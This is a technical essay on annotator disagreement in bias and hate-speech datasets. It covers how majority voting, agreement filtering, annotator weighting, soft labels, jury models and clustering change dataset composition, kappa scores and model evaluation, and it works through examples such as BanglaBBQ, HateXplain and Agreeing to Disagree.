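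Because the method estimates each kind of mistake separately, it can give one person's two labels different weights, whereas a simple majority counts them equally. For example, if an annotator calls 90% of biased sentences biased, but also 40% of neutral ones, their "biased" vote multiplies the odds that a sentence is biased by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Their "not biased" vote divides the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, because they seldom miss bias.

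Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed a related method for crowd work, where some people label carelessly to earn more. MACE assumes that an annotator either knows the answer or chooses a label out of habit, for instance by always clicking "not biased". It estimates how often each annotator labels out of habit and gives less weight to those who do so more often. The software can also keep only the items whose estimated labels have the highest confidence, which turns the weighting into a selection rule.

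These methods work well against careless annotators, but they can make shared mistakes worse. Suppose four annotators mislabel the same 25 of 100 sentences and a fifth labels all 100 correctly. A calculation that starts from the majority labels would rate the four as 100% accurate and the fifth as 75% accurate, and would therefore give the fifth annotator's labels less weight.

On subjective questions, an annotator who holds a less common view can also be mistaken for a spammer. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested MACE and two other ways of discounting suspected spammers on subjective tasks, and concluded that this filtering distorts the distribution of labels. Before reducing an annotator's weight on social-bias text, a project should check their answers to gold items and repeated items. A careless annotator will usually do badly on both, while someone with an unusual but consistent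 view of sexism should do well.

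## How agreement filtering changes what a dataset contains

Annotators disagree more about some kinds of sentences than others, so removing disputed sentences changes the mix that remains. Depending on the selection rule, the same votes can produce a dataset in which most of the bias is subtle or one in which nearly all of it is blatant.

### A thousand sentences under three rules

Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are openly biased, 200 are subtly biased and 700 are neutral. Five annotators vote independently, each voting "biased" with probability 0.95 on an openly biased sentence, 0.60 on a subtly biased one and 0.05 on a neutral one.

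Under a simple majority, the binomial formula gives a probability of being labelled "biased" of 0.999 for an openly biased sentence, 0.683 for a subtly biased one and 0.001 for a neutral one. The "biased" class should therefore contain about 100 openly biased sentences, 137 subtly biased ones and one neutral one, which makes about 58% of the class subtly biased.

If all five annotators must agree, an openly biased sentence enters the "biased" class with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774, and a subtle one with probability 0.60⁵, or 0.078. The class shrinks from 237 sentences to 93, of which 77 are open and 16 (17%) are subtle.

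The table applies each rule to both labels, so a sentence also stays if enough annotators call it "not biased".

| Votes needed for either label | Sentences kept | Labelled "biased" | Subtle share of "biased" class | Wrong labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1,000 | 237 | 58% | 6.4% | 0.54 |
| 4 of 5 | 867 | 165 | 41% | 2.0% | 0.68 |
| 5 of 5 | 637 | 93 | 17% | 0.3% | 1.00 |

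Two thirds of the biased sentences in the original collection were subtly biased. Selecting only sentences on which all annotators agreed keeps 77% of the openly biased sentences and 77% of the neutral ones, but only 9% of the subtly biased ones, whichever label they received. It also removes nearly all the wrong labels, because most of them were on subtly biased sentences that the majority had labelled "not biased".

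The model underestimates how many subtle sentences would be unanimously labelled "biased" because it treats them all as equally hard. If annotators recognised half of the subtle sentences 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average would still be 60%, but 43% of the unanimous "biased" class would be subtle. Nearly all of those would come from the easier half.

### Kappa after filtering

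Kappa rises down the table because filtering removes the sentences with the most disagreement, although no annotator changed a vote. The ten sentences used to explain Fleiss' kappa scored 0.44. Dropping the two on which annotators split three to two leaves four sentences with an agreement of 1 and four with an agreement of 0.6, for a mean of 0.80. The labels are still evenly divided, so chance agreement is still 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.60. Keeping only the four unanimous sentences raises kappa to 1.

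Filtering by agreement raises kappa even when the labels are random. If five annotators chose between two labels by tossing coins, on average 12 sentences in 32 would get at least four matching votes, two of them unanimously. Mean agreement on those 12 would be (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.6) / 12, or 0.67, which gives a kappa of 0.33 and the label "fair". A unanimity rule would keep one sentence in 16, and agreement on the sentences it kept would be "almost perfect". A kappa calculated after filtering therefore partly measures the filter, and authors should report the value for all the items that annotators labelled.

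Some published agreement scores are calculated after items with low agreement have been removed. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models in mental-health services, nine assessors rated 253 subject lines that models had written. The researchers raised the agreement threshold step by step, which increased Krippendorff's alpha, and settled on requiring at least six of the nine to agree. This left 137 lines with an alpha of 0.70. The study calls this step "reliability enhancement", although it removed items and did not make the assessors more reliable. The final score is just above Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, but it means much less than the same score on unfiltered data because 46% of the items were removed to reach it.

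*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) points out the same problem in its own field. Its alphas cover every labelled text, whereas Ullmann (2019) kept only sentences on which a majority of crowd workers agreed before reporting Cohen's kappas of 0.48 to 0.86. Those kappas compared the combined labels of different groups, so filtering did not force them to 1, but they still describe agreement on the easier sentences.

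### Kept and rejected templates in BanglaBBQ

Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBBQ*, wrote 466 question templates about stereotypes in Bangladesh. Each template describes two people, one from a stereotyped group (the target) and one from outside it. One might mention a divorced woman and a married woman who both want to rent a flat, and ask which will cause trouble. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that names the divorced woman has relied on the stereotype.

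Three Bangladeshi students judged all the English templates, and separate teams of three judged the Bangla versions of each category. The students saw the two groups, the ambiguous text and the negative question, but not the intended answer. They chose the group that most people in Bangladesh would think the question pointed to, or "can't tell", and rated how common the attitude was from 1 to 3. A template stayed if at least two of the three English annotators chose the intended target and the average rating was at least 1.5. This rule kept 372 templates, or 80%. The rating requirement removed only two, so almost all the removals came from the vote on the target.

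The table uses the English votes and lists the five categories in order of kappa. The two agreement columns can be calculated from the published kappa and AC1, but are not themselves published.

| Category | Templates | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and political perception | 100 | 69% | 43% | 0.446 | 62% |
| Marital status | 100 | 73% | 58% | 0.351 | 80% |
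| Educational background | 95 | 73% | 62% | 0.286 | 81% |
| Regional origin | 100 | 72% | 64% | 0.224 | 85% |
| Mental-health status | 71 | 82% | 81% | 0.021 | 96% |

Ranking the categories by retention gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by kappa, because the rule counts votes for one particular answer, while kappa rises when annotators consistently distinguish between templates. In the mental-health category, 90% of the votes went to the target, so nearly every template passed. But two votes would have matched by chance 81% of the time, which left little room for the above-chance agreement that kappa measures. In the age category, no answer can have received more than about 59% of the votes. Annotators often agreed that a question pointed to the other group or to nobody, which raised kappa but led to the template being rejected.

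If all three annotators choose the target on six of ten templates and the other group on the remaining four, kappa is 1 and the rule keeps 60%. If two choose the target and one chooses the other group on every template, kappa is −0.5, the lowest possible value for three annotators, and the rule keeps everything. Kappa in BanglaBBQ therefore doesn't show whether the kept templates are good or whether a category was well written. The age templates may have failed more often because their sources document Bangladesh's political situation rather than each stereotype. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that these stereotypes rest mainly on the annotators' judgement.

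*PakBBQ* (2025), a Pakistani test whose protocol Gomes and colleagues adapted, treated a template as unreliable if its Fleiss' kappa was below 0.2. This cannot work for a single question under the standard formula. With n annotators, the kappa of one item is always −1/(n − 1), or undefined if they are unanimous. The threshold makes sense only if each annotator makes several judgements per template, or if chance agreement is calculated from all the templates together. Even then, a template would pass if every annotator named the wrong group.

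### Higher bias scores on the kept templates

Gomes and colleagues tested four language models on both the kept and the rejected templates, which few dataset builders do. Their bias score is roughly the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. For GPT-4.1-mini in English, the score was 0.475 on the kept templates and 0.179 on the rejected ones, and it would have been about 0.42 over all 466 templates. The model correctly answered "unknown" 37% of the time on kept templates and 59% on rejected ones. When it named someone, its answer fitted the stereotype about 88% of the time on kept templates and 72% on rejected ones.

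All four models scored higher on the kept templates than on the rejected ones in both languages, and the confidence intervals for the two sets overlapped in only one of the eight comparisons. The paper warns that the sets contain different mixtures of categories. The age and political perception category accounts for 38 of the 94 rejected templates but only 62 of the 372 kept ones, while mental health accounts for three of the rejected templates.

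The published scores by category allow a rough check. If GPT-4.1-mini had been as biased on each rejected template as on the average kept template in the same category, its English score on the rejected set would have been about 0.47, almost the same as on the kept set, so the mix of categories explains none of its gap. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bias was close to zero on the age templates, the mix explains about a third of the English gap.

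A second caveat is that Gomes and colleagues settled on using only the English votes after the first model runs, replacing a rule that had pooled the two languages for the age category. The annotators never saw the models' answers, but anyone who chooses a rule after seeing results could unintentionally favour one that makes them more striking. Gomes and colleagues therefore also tried rules based on the Bangla votes alone and on both languages. The kept templates still had higher scores for every model and language, although the intervals now overlapped in two or three of the eight comparisons. The direction of the result seems sound, but its size depends somewhat on the rule.

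Some rejected templates probably fail to express a recognisable stereotype, so removing them takes out questions that could not have detected one. But the selection rule also favours the best-known stereotypes, which are especially likely to appear in models' training text. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.475 therefore applies to stereotypes that three students readily recognised, and it may overstate the model's bias on less familiar ones.

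### Pass rates in four languages

The unanimity rule in the Reddit dataset by Sun, which reduced 26,020 candidate posts to 17,258, had very different effects in its four languages.

| Language | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7,527 | 3,574 | 47% |
| English | 6,733 | 3,615 | 54% |
| French | 5,348 | 4,521 | 85% |
| German | 6,412 | 5,548 | 87% |

The pass rate depends on how many candidates contain a stereotype as well as on how often annotators agree, because the rule also removed posts that all three annotators judged free of stereotypes. The German and Spanish pass rates therefore don't show that German speakers agree about stereotypes and Spanish speakers don't. A language would have a pass rate of 50% if half its candidates contained a stereotype and annotators agreed on every post, or if all its candidates contained one but annotators agreed on only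 half. Sun gives no breakdown of the 8,762 rejected posts that would separate these cases.

Differences in the earlier filtering could be part of the explanation. Before annotation, Sun removed quotations, ambiguous posts and posts that did not connect a group with a trait. This kept 68% of the Spanish posts but only 51% of the French ones, so the French annotators may have received clearer material. The filtering can't explain the gap between English and German, since it kept 59% of the English posts and 60% of the German ones.

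The rule may also be especially likely to discard posts about more than one identity. Each annotator could choose only one label, so a post that stereotypes Muslim women could get two votes for religion and one for gender. The rule would then discard it, although all three annotators had seen a stereotype. Positive and negative stereotypes also had separate labels, so annotators could split over "women are too caring to run a company", which one person might read as a compliment and another as an insult.

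None of this is visible in the finished dataset, because Sun then took exactly 3,000 posts from each language. The languages look equally well represented, but a much smaller share of Spanish posts than German posts passed the agreement filter. It is unclear whether this affected the results. Sun measured how consistently each model favoured one of two alternatives, and the averages for Spanish and German were almost identical, at 0.315 and 0.319.

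### Whether subtle bias divides annotators more

The thousand-sentence model assumes that annotators recognise subtle bias less reliably than open bias. *Understanding Abuse* (2017), an early attempt to classify abusive language, supports this, describing annotation as considerably harder when abuse is implicit. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of how people abuse conversational software, expert annotators found implicit abuse particularly hard to tell from harmless remarks. They had to infer a user's tone from cues such as the capital letters in "I KNOW!!!!". They also disagreed about some explicit language, including "wtf", which can express surprise as well as hostility.

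*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), which covers posts that combine text and images, found that annotators agreed more often on whether a post contained implicit hate than on whether it contained explicit hate. The paper suggests this may be because its codebook explained implicit hate more fully, as the researchers had expected it to be difficult to label. Another possible reason is that a slur can be hateful from one writer and affectionate from another, and the posts gave few clues about who was writing.

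A strict rule therefore does not necessarily remove subtle bias, and better instructions may help preserve it. In the thousand-sentence model, if guidelines raised an annotator's chance of recognising a subtle sentence from 60% to 85%, unanimity would keep 89 of the 200 subtle sentences as "biased" instead of 16, and subtle sentences would make up 53% of that class.

Without such guidelines, requiring unanimity could seriously damage a dataset built to study implicit hate. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), a majority of annotators agreed on the label for 95.3% of tweets, but all of them agreed for only 45.6%. Majority voting labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate and 933 as explicit hate. A unanimity rule would have removed more than half the tweets, and the implicit hate class would probably have lost the largest share.

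### Fewer offensive posts and higher accuracy

The clearest evidence on class balance comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021). Five crowd workers in the United States labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 presidential election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The paper reports the number of tweets with each split of votes, so a reader can apply stricter rules to the same data and recalculate kappa. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later tested language models on these tweets. The last column combines its results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at each level of agreement.

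| Votes needed for either label | Tweets kept | Offensive share | Fleiss' kappa | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10,753 | 31% | 0.36 | 80.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 7,691 | 26% | 0.59 | 88.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 4,535 | 19% | 1.00 | 94.0% |

A unanimity rule would keep half of the tweets with a non-offensive majority label but only a quarter of those with an offensive one. The loss is larger than in ordinary text because Leonardelli and colleagues used an ensemble of classifiers to find tweets likely to cause disagreement. By their estimate of the votes for the 400,000 tweets they sampled from, the rule would keep about 74% of non-offensive tweets and 30% of offensive ones, and the offensive share would fall from 11% to 5%. The effect is similar in HateXplain, where *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found disagreement on 67.9% of offensive test posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5%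 of normal ones.

GPT-4o's accuracy rises by almost 14 percentage points down the table, although the model and its answers are the same in every row. It agreed with the majority label on 94.0% of unanimous tweets, 80.7% of those that split four to one and 59.9% of those that split three to two. On the disputed tweets, it matched the majority about as often as the human votes did, which was 80% for a four-to-one split and 60% for a three-to-two split. Lu and colleagues interpret the decline as a failure to handle ambiguous language, but a low score on disputed tweets would be expected if the right answer is unsettled, and it doesn't show that the model reads them worse than people do.

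Filtering can still hide models' faults. On tweets that three of five people called non-offensive, the language models were only 45.8% accurate, because they tended to flag doubtful cases as offensive. A moderation system with this tendency would remove many posts that most people consider acceptable, and a test using only unanimous tweets would barely reveal the problem.

Most entrants in OffensEval 2020, a contest to detect offensive tweets, reported an F1 above 0.90. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that are flagged.) Leonardelli and colleagues suspected that the task looked easy because the test set had few disputed tweets. They had five workers relabel 1,173 of the English test tweets, and at least four agreed on 90% of them. They then rescored 81 of the 85 submitted systems at each level of agreement. The average F1 was 0.915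 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on tweets on which four of the five agreed, and 0.656 on the rest.

The relabelled sample had about as much disagreement as the researchers estimated for ordinary tweets, so most of the test may have been easy simply because most tweets are, not because the organisers removed difficult ones. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) tested several models on the tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree* and found the same decline with agreement.

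Keeping every item only partly solves the problem, because a majority label still leaves out the judgements of annotators who disagreed. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared a classifier's predictions with individual annotators' opinions, after estimating which opinions were stable and which were noise. In toxic comment detection, the classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

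### The case for filtering

When a test's correct answers are disputed, a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. This matters most for diagnostic tests, where each item is meant to isolate one kind of mistake. *HateCheck* (2020) is a set of short, purpose-written cases for testing hate speech detectors. Five trained annotators checked each of its 3,901 cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. *HateCheck* then excluded the 22 cases on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label.

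They had made the cases by filling templates with the names of different groups, so removing only those 22 would have left fewer hateful cases about some groups than others. They therefore removed all 173 cases made from the same templates, 4% of the dataset, which kept the groups in balance. Filtering did little harm here because almost all the cases were as clear as they were meant to be.

Strict selection can also help in training. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on 900 unanimous tweets and obtained an F1 of 0.746, compared with 0.639 for 900 tweets that had split three to two. Training on 2,700 tweets from all three levels of agreement gave 0.745, so tripling the data did not help. The best mixture of their own tweets combined unanimous and four-to-one tweets and reached 0.755. That classifier also scored highest on the three-to-two test tweets, even though its training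 set contained no tweets with that split.

The disputed labels were still useful, however. When the researchers replaced the labels on the three-to-two tweets with random ones, F1 fell from 0.639 to 0.505. Their training sets were also half offensive at every level of agreement, whereas a project that simply discards disputed items will lose a disproportionate share of its offensive examples. The result may not apply to newer systems, since Lu and colleagues found that including disputed tweets when training large language models improved both their accuracy and their match with human opinion. A project with enough resources should train with and without the disputed items and compare the results.

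The strongest reason to filter is to remove wrong labels, as their fall from 6.4% to 0.3% in the thousand-sentence model suggests. But even the strictest rule will keep a wrong label if every annotator makes the same mistake.

Disputed items can be revised instead of deleted. In WarBias, at least one first-round reviewer flagged 223 triplets. A unanimity rule would have discarded them, but Makovska and colleagues used the flags to guide revisions. Revision suits text that researchers wrote themselves, because they can repair a clumsy sentence and keep the stereotype it was meant to test. For posts collected from the internet, Wang and colleagues warn that discarding items annotators disagree on may lose the ambiguous cases that best reflect real use, and may reinforce bias.

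### What to publish

The number of votes for each label on every item, including rejected items, is the most useful thing to release. Anyone can then apply a different selection rule, calculate kappa before and after filtering, or check whether a model's score depends on the easy items. Gomes and colleagues released all 466 templates with their validation outcomes and vote counts, so others can repeat the comparison between kept and rejected templates. If privacy or copyright prevents the release of rejected text, readers could still answer many of the same questions from a table of vote splits by category.

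Even a one-line summary of the votes helps readers judge the effect of a filter. *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (2026) had six native speakers choose the unbiased response in each of 30 cases, and kept the 27 in which at least three chose the intended one. Of those 27 cases, four received all six votes, seven received five, nine received four and seven received only three. A rule requiring a true majority of at least four votes would therefore have kept 20 cases. The benchmark's average agreement of 72% covers only the kept cases, and including the three rejected ones would reduce it to between 64% and 68%. Each kept case became eight test questions, so the seven cases with only three votes account for 56 of the benchmark's 216 questions.

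Authors should report the number of items before and after selection for each category, language and label, because a single retention rate can hide wide variation. Retention in BanglaBBQ was 80% overall but ranged from 62% to 96%, and in the Reddit dataset it was 66% overall but ranged from 47% to 87%. If the rule keeps only items with a particular label, authors should also separate the items that annotators rejected unanimously from those on which they disagreed. For social-bias text, a breakdown by open and subtle bias would be especially useful, although someone would have to label that distinction before filtering.

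When a dataset is meant for testing models, authors can report accuracy at each level of agreement as well as overall. They should also choose the selection rule before running any model, or show the results under the other rules they considered.

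## Whose judgement the majority label records

A majority label records the view of most of the annotators who labelled that item. When each item has only a few annotators, one or none of them may belong to the group that the comment describes.

### One annotator in five

Suppose five annotators label 100 comments, and ten of the comments are about a minority that one annotator belongs to. That annotator finds all ten demeaning, and the other four annotators find none of them so. On the remaining 90 comments, the annotators' backgrounds make no difference. All five agree on 70 of these, and one annotator dissents on each of the other 20, with each annotator dissenting four times.

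| Comments | Number | Votes for "biased" | Majority label | Agreement on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, no dissent | 30 | 5 of 5 | biased | 1.0 |
| Biased, one dissenter | 10 | 4 of 5 | biased | 0.6 |
| About the minority | 10 | 1 of 5 | not biased | 0.6 |
| Not biased, one dissenter | 10 | 1 of 5 | not biased | 0.6 |
| Not biased, no dissent | 40 | 0 of 5 | not biased | 1.0 |

Mean agreement is 0.88 and chance agreement is 0.513, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.75, which is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. On the ten comments about the minority, kappa is −0.25, the lowest value possible with five annotators. Someone who receives only the majority labels will see all ten marked "not biased" and won't know that the only annotator from the minority objected. A unanimity rule would drop these comments, as it drops much subtle bias. Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy would reduce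 the influence of the annotator who objected.

Comparing each annotator with the majority only hints at the problem. Cohen's kappa between the outvoted annotator's labels and the majority labels is 0.72, compared with 0.92 for each of the others. Project organisers might conclude that this person was a little careless. They would have to calculate agreement separately for the comments about each group to find the real pattern.

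Recruiting more annotators from the same pool makes the majority label less likely to match the minority's judgement. Suppose a fifth of the pool belongs to a minority whose members always disagree with everyone else about certain comments. One randomly chosen annotator will give the minority's answer on 20% of those comments. A majority vote among five annotators will give it on 6%, and a vote among fifteen on 0.4%.

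Real groups are never this uniform, and an outvoted annotator can be wrong, but the pattern is plausible. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of annotation research, cites a study in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group.

### How closely annotators match the majority

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) used three existing datasets to measure how evenly majority labels represent the annotators.

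| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 40 | 14,071 |
| Emotion | 82 | about 2,600 | 58,011 |
| Hate speech | 18 | about 4,800 | 27,665 |

They made eight yes-or-no tasks from these: hate speech, positive sentiment and six emotions. They then calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the items that annotator had labelled. Most annotators matched the majority about equally well on joy. On disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and on sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority.

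Some of this spread has nothing to do with perspective. Disgust is a rare label, which lowers kappa. The sentiment annotators labelled only about 40 items each, so kappas around 0.4 would vary with a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 even if everyone agreed with the majority equally well. Each annotator's own vote also counts towards the majority, which raises kappa. If three people chose labels by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. Leaving out the annotator's own vote would remove this effect.

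Only the sentiment dataset had the background information needed to compare groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences between political moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) were not significant, nor was the difference between men and women.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.27. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen White one about 45% of the time. The overall test for race (p = 0.02) implies about 2,390 observations, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators. If some people were counted more than once, the true p-value is higher. Even p = 0.02 would miss the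 threshold of 0.017 set by a standard correction for testing race, gender and politics.

Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore show convincingly that majority labels fit some annotators much better than others. Their evidence that the misfit varies with annotators' race is suggestive, and it comes from sentiment labelling. They did not test whether the misfit is larger for text about the annotators' own group, the only text affected in the example above.

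### Stronger claims in *The Consensus Trap*

Munir and colleagues go much further. They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences, and describe majority voting as a primary site of demographic discrimination. They counted 252 papers (73%) that focused on the Global North and 35 (10%) that focused on the Global South. But they organise other people's findings into themes and do not estimate the size of any effect, so their claims depend on the strength of the studies they cite.

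One claim is that majority voting typically defaults to "a Western, White, male perspective". A source for this is *NLPositionality*, in which Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabel 300 items each from Social Chemistry, which contains judgements of everyday behaviour, and Dynahate, which contains hate speech. They averaged each demographic group's labels for every item and correlated the averages with each dataset's original labels.

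| Group | New labels, Social Chemistry | Correlation | New labels, Dynahate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,082 | 0.73 | 1,798 | 0.65 |
| Women | 4,368 | 0.74 | 2,357 | 0.63 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 1,831 | 0.69 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 287 | 0.56 |
| From English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| From Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 154 | 0.47 |

These results don't support the description "male", because men and women matched the original labels about equally well and most of the original annotators of both datasets were women. Non-binary people matched the labels less well than either group. "Western" fits only loosely, because on Social Chemistry people from Confucian countries came closer to the original labels than people from Protestant Europe, at 0.65.

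Santy and colleagues report closer alignment with White people, but their method favours large groups. White volunteers supplied about six labels per Dynahate item and Black volunteers about one, and an average of six labels is less noisy than a single label. By a rough estimate from the Spearman-Brown formula and each group's published alpha, if both groups' views were equally close to the original labels, having fewer labels would by itself lower the correlation for Black volunteers to about 0.5 on Dynahate and 0.6 on Social Chemistry. The actual figures are 0.56 and 0.61. A fair comparison would use the same number of labels from each group. Even then, the result would reflect the choice of text and annotators as well as the effect of voting.

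Munir and colleagues also write that changing the composition of a jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. The figure comes from *Jury Learning* (2022), in which Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a model that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify their preferred jury. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's implicit jury, and the resulting classifications differed on 14% of items. Munir and colleagues report the figure accurately, but the model predicted the jurors' votes, and 86% of classifications stayed the same under a very different jury. Gordon, Patel and colleagues also connect the change to their model's better predictions of individual jurors, so the model may account for some of the 14%.

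The review's claim that high agreement scores require "eliminating divergent annotators or labels" is wrong as stated. Removing either will raise kappa, but so will clear instructions. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement without the removal of any annotators. One of the works the review cites for the claim is the cross-replication study by Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, who instead criticise fixed thresholds for interpreting kappa.

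### The line between hateful and offensive

HateXplain has no information about its annotators' backgrounds, but it shows where they disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found disagreement on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), the annotators were divided between "hateful" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal".

The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. The study measured the overlap between two people's highlights as the number of words both had marked divided by the number either had marked. On these boundary posts, the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs who disagreed had marked exactly the same words. This is evidence against careless reading as the main cause of disagreement, and suggests that people saw the same insult but differed over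 how bad it was.

The study then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels. Another learned from soft labels, which keep the distribution of votes, so a post with two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" counts as 67% hateful and 33% offensive. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs to classify a post.

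| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Soft labels did not change the gap, and separate outputs widened it. The study concludes that the problem is in the annotation and that no change to training will fix it.

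That conclusion is too strong for this test, because "accuracy" means matching the majority label. On a post that split two to one, the three annotators match the majority only 67% of the time on average, so the first model's 58% is about nine points below a person's score. A soft-label model that exactly reproduced a 67–33 split would still give the majority label as its answer, and would score no higher than a model that was certain of that label. The study would have had to compare the predicted split with the actual one to see whether soft labels helped. Averaging 106 outputs is also another vote, as the paper acknowledges, and it can hide the minority views that the separate outputs had learned.

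The bottom row of the table is better evidence for keeping the votes. The model trained on majority labels was most confident in its mistakes, while the model with separate outputs was much less confident in its own. A moderation system could use that uncertainty to send disputed posts to a person.

The study also proposes replacing the two labels with a graded scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target. Recruitment would come with conditions, including proper pay, content warnings and mental-health support, because these annotators would be reading abuse aimed at their own communities.

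### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest alternative is to release the individual labels and leave the decision to whoever uses the data. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release: the majority label alone, the distribution of votes, each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, and those labels with information about the annotator's background. In the example of 100 comments, the distribution would not distinguish the ten comments about the minority from the ten where the dissenter varied, because all twenty have one "biased" vote in five. Anonymous identifiers would show that the same person dissented on all ten comments about the minority, and background information would suggest why.

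Releasing more information about annotators also makes them easier to identify. The sentiment dataset had only two Middle Eastern annotators, and adding their age and gender might be enough for a colleague to recognise them. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommend releasing background information only when a project can do so responsibly.

**Soft labels.** If s is the share of annotators who voted "biased" and q is the probability of "biased" that a model predicts, training typically minimises

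−[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q equals s, so three votes in five push the model towards 60%. A majority label would replace s with 1 and push the model towards certainty. Soft labels take little effort to produce and need no information about annotators, but they treat an organised minority and scattered mistakes alike. They are also imprecise when there are few votes. As an estimate of opinion in a wider population, three votes in five has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

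A model can make a separate prediction for each annotator. The usual design has a shared part that processes the text and a small output for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. Someone must still decide how to combine the predictions. In *Jury Learning*, the user sets how many seats each group gets, and the system draws annotators from the dataset to fill them, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this for many juries and takes the median of their averages. Gordon and colleagues report an average error of 0.62 in predicting the ratings of jurors chosen by moderators, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

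A jury makes explicit whose views count, which a majority vote does not. It requires background information about the annotators and enough labels from each one to learn how that person labels. If a dataset had only one annotator from a minority group, that person would fill every jury seat reserved for the group.

**Clusters of like-minded annotators.** Grouping annotators reduces the number of outputs and gives each one more data. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group them by their labels alone:

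1. For each pair of annotators, calculate Cohen's kappa on the items both labelled, and treat one minus kappa as the distance between them.
2. Sort the annotators into a few clusters, usually three, so that people who agree are together.
3. Take a majority label within each cluster, with another annotator breaking ties.
4. Train a model to predict each cluster's label, and take a majority vote of the predictions.

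They tested ways of combining such predictions on 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. Their summary gives the best method for 39 of these datasets. A shared model with a separate output layer per cluster performed best on 18, a shared model with one layer for all clusters on 14, and separate models on four. Plain majority labels performed best on the other three, which were sentiment in Oromo and emotion in Amharic and Nigerian Pidgin.

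Most of those datasets can't show whether clustering helps, because the same few people labelled every item and each person became a cluster of one. Clusters of more than one person formed in only 15 datasets. In all 15, the best clustered model beat the model trained on majority labels, and in 13 it also beat the best model of individual annotators. The exceptions were hate speech in Igbo and emotion in Oromo, where individual models led by 0.6 points.

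In some of the comparisons where clustering beat majority labels, the majority-label model had hardly learned anything. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, it had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 23.5, against 71.8 for the best clustered model. Since 55% of those texts are negative, always answering "negative" would score about 23.7. For Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, the same as always answering "neutral". These look like failed training runs, and they inflate the apparent benefit of clustering. Small differences also deserve little weight, because the same method scores 64.0 on Tigrinya hate speech in one of the paper's tables and 73.7 in another.

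Belay and colleagues scored every method against the majority label, so their results show that clusters can help predict that label, but don't show that clusters preserve the views of annotators outside the majority. In the example of 100 comments, even if the outvoted annotator were alone in a cluster, the other two clusters would win the final vote on all ten comments.

### When annotators disagree with themselves

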